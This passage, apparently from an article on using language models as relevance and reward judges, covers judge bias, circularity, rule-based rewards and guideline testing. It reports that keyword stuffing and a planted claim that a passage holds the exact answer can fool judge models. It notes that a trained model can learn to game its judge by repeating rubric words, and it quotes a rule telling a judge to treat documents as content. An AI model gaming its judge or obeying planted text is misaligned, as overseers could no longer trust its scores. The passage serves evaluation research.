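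Some disagreements came from different readings of the topic. For a question about disposing of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a document about recycling batteries and light bulbs, but the assessor rejected it. For "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", the assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage. UMBRELA rejected the passage, and the researchers agreed with its grade.

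### How model judges go wrong

UMBRELA tended to grade passages higher than the assessors did. It gave the top grade to 384 passages that they put one grade lower, and to only 263 that they also gave the top grade. Smaller models can be worse. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two TREC collections. The models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the assessors had, and only 5% to 12% lower. Their confidence was about as high for wrong grades as for correct ones, so a developer can't find the mistakes by looking for low confidence.

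Yu and colleagues also asked the models to choose the better of two passages, then asked again with the order reversed. In 24% to 45% of cases, a model chose a different passage the second time. When it chose the same passage both times, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. Asking twice and treating differing choices as a tie therefore removes many errors, but it takes twice as many model calls.

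Language models don't always rate too generously. In the TREC test by Thomas and colleagues, GPT-4 with one of the best prompts was too strict. It labeled 44% of documents irrelevant, compared with 33% for the assessors. A developer therefore has to measure whether a particular model and prompt are too generous or too strict. The direction matters because, in simulations with human assessors, accepting too many documents disrupted system rankings more than accepting too few.

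Many of the wrongly accepted passages contain the query's words. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inserting queries into passages of 100 random words. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. Adding the query to real but irrelevant passages fooled the nine models more often, but usually raised the grade only slightly. GPT-4o was fairly resistant. When a sentence before the passage claimed that it contained the exact answer, most of the larger models ignored the claim.

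This is keyword stuffing, the trick web publishers used on early search engines, and matching words mislead people too. Alaofi and colleagues worried more that ordinary agreement scores could hide the problem. The simplest prompt scored well on kappa, one such measure, but was among the most vulnerable to keyword stuffing.

A model can also accept a relevant document without having found what makes it relevant. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) had models mark relevant passages in Wikipedia articles where human assessors had already highlighted every relevant passage. The models' choices often differed from the assessors', especially when the relevant text was a short passage in a long article or was scattered across it. Two people would also highlight somewhat different sentences, so not every mismatch is an error. Some models accepted too many documents, while larger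 and newer ones accepted too few. For preference labeling, the risk is that a model picks the right answer because it is longer or sounds more confident, and then picks the wrong answer when that one is longer or sounds more confident.

### When the judge is also a contestant

Ian Soboroff, who works on TREC at NIST, objects to model judges even if they make few mistakes. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) argues that judging and searching are the same task, since both predict which documents are relevant. Whoever writes the answer key gets a perfect score on it, while a better system must disagree with the key somewhere and loses points when it does. If GPT-4o writes the key, no later model can score higher than GPT-4o, even if it is better at identifying relevant documents.

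The argument proves that a better system can't get a perfect score, but not that it will lose to a worse one. Suppose a judge is right on 90 of 100 documents. A flawless system agrees with the judge on 90. A system that is right on 80, with mistakes unrelated to the judge's, agrees on about 74, so the flawless system still wins. But a system built from the judge itself agrees on all 100 and beats the flawless one, even though it is right on only 90.

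Teams can easily build such a system. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) describes one that a University of Waterloo team entered in the 2024 track to show the danger. The team pooled the top results of 15 searches, had GPT-4o grade them and then compare the best ones in pairs, and submitted the resulting order. Its prompt differed from UMBRELA's. The entry came fifth under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under the assessors'.

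Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team doing something similar by re-sorting all the entries with UMBRELA's grades. This improved the results according to the human judgments, so honest teams would want to do it. But it made UMBRELA unreliable as a test. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's judgments but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human judgments. Among the five best systems, the two sets of judgments disagreed about the order of seven of the ten pairs (a tau of -0.40).

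Even without re-sorting, tau among the top 20 systems was only 0.51. Part of this disagreement is unavoidable, because the best systems have similar scores and 27 topics are too few to separate them reliably. Two human assessors would also order some of them differently. But researchers usually need a test collection to show that a new system beats the best existing ones, and the evidence for model judges is weakest for that comparison.

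Soboroff accepts that human judgments also impose a ceiling, but he defends it by arguing that search engines exist to serve people. He allows that a model can be a fair judge if it has information that the systems it is judging lack, for example because it was trained on human judgments on the same topics. He also accepts that a model's labels may be good enough to use as noisy training data.

Another defense is that a company may be able to run a slow, expensive judge on a sample of queries but not on every search. Thomas and colleagues suggest that teaching a cheaper system to imitate the judge may then be a reasonable goal. They found no sign that Bing had started to fit the judge's quirks, which they could check because they had the searchers' own feedback.

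The gap in cost may not last. Jev, a model that returns decisions instead of text, reportedly costs up to a hundred times less to run than leading language models. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026) tested it both for judging documents and for re-sorting search results. Re-sorting raised nDCG@10 from 0.333 to 0.633 on a collection judged by a language model, but only from 0.356 to 0.403 on one judged by experts. The collections differ in other ways, including the length of their documents, but circularity, where a model is scored against a model's judgments, would produce the same pattern.

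### Do the models of 2026 change this?

Recent tests mostly repeat the earlier pattern. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) had three models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, judge Brazilian legal documents that four experts had already graded. The models were again too generous, and their kappas were 0.32 to 0.53. Their grades still ranked 15 search systems much as the experts' grades did (tau above 0.90) on measures that reward putting the best documents first, but less closely on plain precision and recall. Some model rankings were closer to the experts' combined ranking than a single expert's was, even though each expert's grades had gone into the combination. Jev matched the reference grades exactly only 53% to 65% of the time, but it also ranked systems with a tau of 0.90 to 0.93.

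Newer versions aren't always better judges. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that on the 2019 TREC collection, with UMBRELA's prompt, GPT-4o mini matched the assessors' grade for 55.8% of passages and GPT-5 mini for only 35.6%. With a different prompt, GPT-5 mini agreed with the assessors more often than GPT-4o mini did, at 45.1% compared with 39.0%. Google's small Flash Lite models mostly improved from one release to the next, while its Flash models improved and then leveled off.

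Most of these models are small or inexpensive. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, agreed closely with three graduate students (kappas of 0.82 to 0.88) and ranked four leading models in the same order as the students. But it was sorting answers into three categories, which may be easier than deciding what a stranger wanted from a search. Stronger models will probably be harder to mislead with planted words, but they don't solve the circularity problem, because developers will build the strongest models into the systems that need judging.

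### Turning written rules into reward

Developers also use a model judge's verdicts to train another model. Anthropic's constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues described in 2022, was an early example. A model first criticized and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests, following written principles, and then learned from the rewritten answers. Next it wrote pairs of answers, and a judge model used a randomly chosen principle to estimate how likely each answer was to be the better one. A reward model learned about harmlessness from these estimates and about helpfulness from people's choices.

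A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves much to the judge's interpretation. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues introduced in 2024, divide the desired behavior into true-or-false statements. For example, when the model should refuse a request, the answer should contain a short apology, state that the model can't help, and not lecture the user. A judge model estimates the probability that each statement is true. A formula with adjustable weights combines the estimates, and training adds the result to the ordinary helpfulness score. A model trained this way scored 97.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels.

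DeepMind had similarly separated rules from preferences for Sparrow, but people checked whether answers followed the rules. The model judge makes it practical to check every answer against every rule during training.

Developers can also compute the reward from a separate rubric for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions this way. The rubric for the cooked rice question might award five points for a safe number of days and three for the warning about the counter, and deduct four for claiming that reheating makes old rice safe. An answer with only the number of days would earn 5 of 8 points, or 0.63. An answer that meets both requirements but adds the false claim would earn 4 of 8, or 0.50. Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall grade than when they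 added up fixed points.

Writing a rubric for every prompt by hand is expensive, so developers often have a model do it. Somebody needs to check the rubrics, since model-written ones misled people in *RubricBench*. The ten-item checklist from *Rubrics Carry the Standard* would penalize good answers most of the time if it were used as a reward.

A judge's other weaknesses also matter more in training. If it accepts answers because they repeat words from the rubric, the model will learn to repeat those words. A penalty for unsupported claims helps only if the judge can recognize them, and a judge from the same family as the model may make the same mistakes. This is overoptimization again, with a prompt and a judge model in place of labelers' choices. People, or a model other than the judge, should therefore evaluate the finished system.

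Microsoft has trained on a model's judgments too. According to Thomas and colleagues, retraining parts of Bing's ranking software on GPT-4's labels produced about six months' worth of improvement in one step. That result is more impressive if Microsoft measured the improvement with searchers' feedback than if it used GPT-4's labels.

### When the policy changes

OpenAI's main practical argument for rule-based rewards was that human labels go out of date. Mu and colleagues gave the example of labelers who favored answers that referred people at risk of self-harm to a US hotline. That doesn't help someone in another country, and correcting it in human data means paying for new labels.

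Suppose a developer has 200,000 preference pairs about medical questions, labeled under guidelines that favored refusing, and now wants the model to give general information. At two minutes per pair, labelers would need more than 6,600 hours to relabel them. A model judge could apply the new guidelines in a day or so, and the developer could compare the old and new labels to see which choices the revision changed.

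Relabeling can't fix pairs in which neither answer is acceptable under the new policy. If both answers refuse a request the new policy allows, the judge can only choose the more polite refusal, so the developer also has to generate new answers. Judges that score new answers during training, as in rule-based rewards, avoid this problem because they don't depend on stored pairs.

Because a language model labels quickly, it also spreads a badly written rule quickly. It will usually apply an absurd instruction 200,000 times, whereas some human labelers would object or at least ask about it.

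### Writing for a model judge

Guidelines for a model can leave out much of what people need. Thomas and colleagues dropped TREC's advice on staying consistent across documents, because the model judged each document separately. The guidelines can also omit encouragement and explanations of the rating software, and describing the model's role may make its judgments worse. Adding criteria doesn't reliably improve results. *TRUE* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025) gave models a detailed rubric covering intent, coverage, specificity, accuracy and usefulness. The rubric ranked systems better than UMBRELA's short prompt in some tests and clearly worse in others.

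Sometimes the text to be judged can be shorter too. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o agreed with TREC's assessors about as well from an 80-token summary (roughly 60 words) as from the full text. But summaries changed how often it gave each grade, and they made a smaller model erratic. Shortening is a bad idea for chatbot answers, because the summary may omit the one sentence that contains the fault.

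A search rater can look up an obscure query or recall what was in the news, but a model may have only what the developer puts in the prompt, so the prompt needs to include the user's purpose, location and date. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) supports writing out the searcher's need in full. In the Bing researchers' test, adding TREC's description of which documents should count as relevant raised kappa by 0.06.

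The guideline writer also has to decide how much the judge may infer. One TREC document gave accurate clues about the Roman general Marius without naming him. UMBRELA rated it perfectly relevant to a question about Marius, but the human assessor rated it irrelevant. People who work together can settle such a case in a chat room and remember the decision, but for a model, somebody has to add it to the prompt.

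Guidelines for a model need to warn it not to obey the document it is judging, which guidelines for people seldom need to do. Fernandes and Pereira told Jev to treat each document as search content, not as an instruction. Requiring the model to quote the passage that justifies each grade is also useful, because software can check that the quotation appears in the text, and a person can check a sample of quotations to see whether they support the grades.

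### Testing a wording on human-checked cases

Nobody can tell by reading which wording will work, so the guideline author has to test several. The test needs cases with trustworthy verdicts, preferably from the people who had the need or, for a policy question, from the people responsible for the policy. The author tries the wordings on half the cases and checks the best one on the other half. When Thomas and colleagues simulated this 1,000 times, with 1,500 documents in each half, the best paraphrase from the first half beat the original wording on the second half 989 times.

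Choosing a wording is riskier with a smaller set of cases. With 200 cases and 85% agreement, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, so the best of 40 wordings may have scored highest by chance.

The set should include traps, such as an irrelevant text stuffed with the words of the request or a confident answer with an invented source. The author should score the traps separately, because a judge that fails all 20 traps in a set of 500 cases can still agree with people 96% of the time. The author should also count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately, because a judge that accepts too much and one that rejects too much can have the same kappa.

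Testing continues once the judge is in use. At Bing, trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent judgments every week, and specialists investigate if the pattern of disagreement changes. The specialists side with the model about as often as with the assessors. Microsoft also has the model regularly relabel a fixed set of queries, and the results should stay the same from day to day. A new model version needs the full test again, as the drop from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini shows.

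After a policy change, people have to relabel the affected test cases before anyone tests a new wording. Otherwise the wording that scores best will be the one that still applies the old policy.
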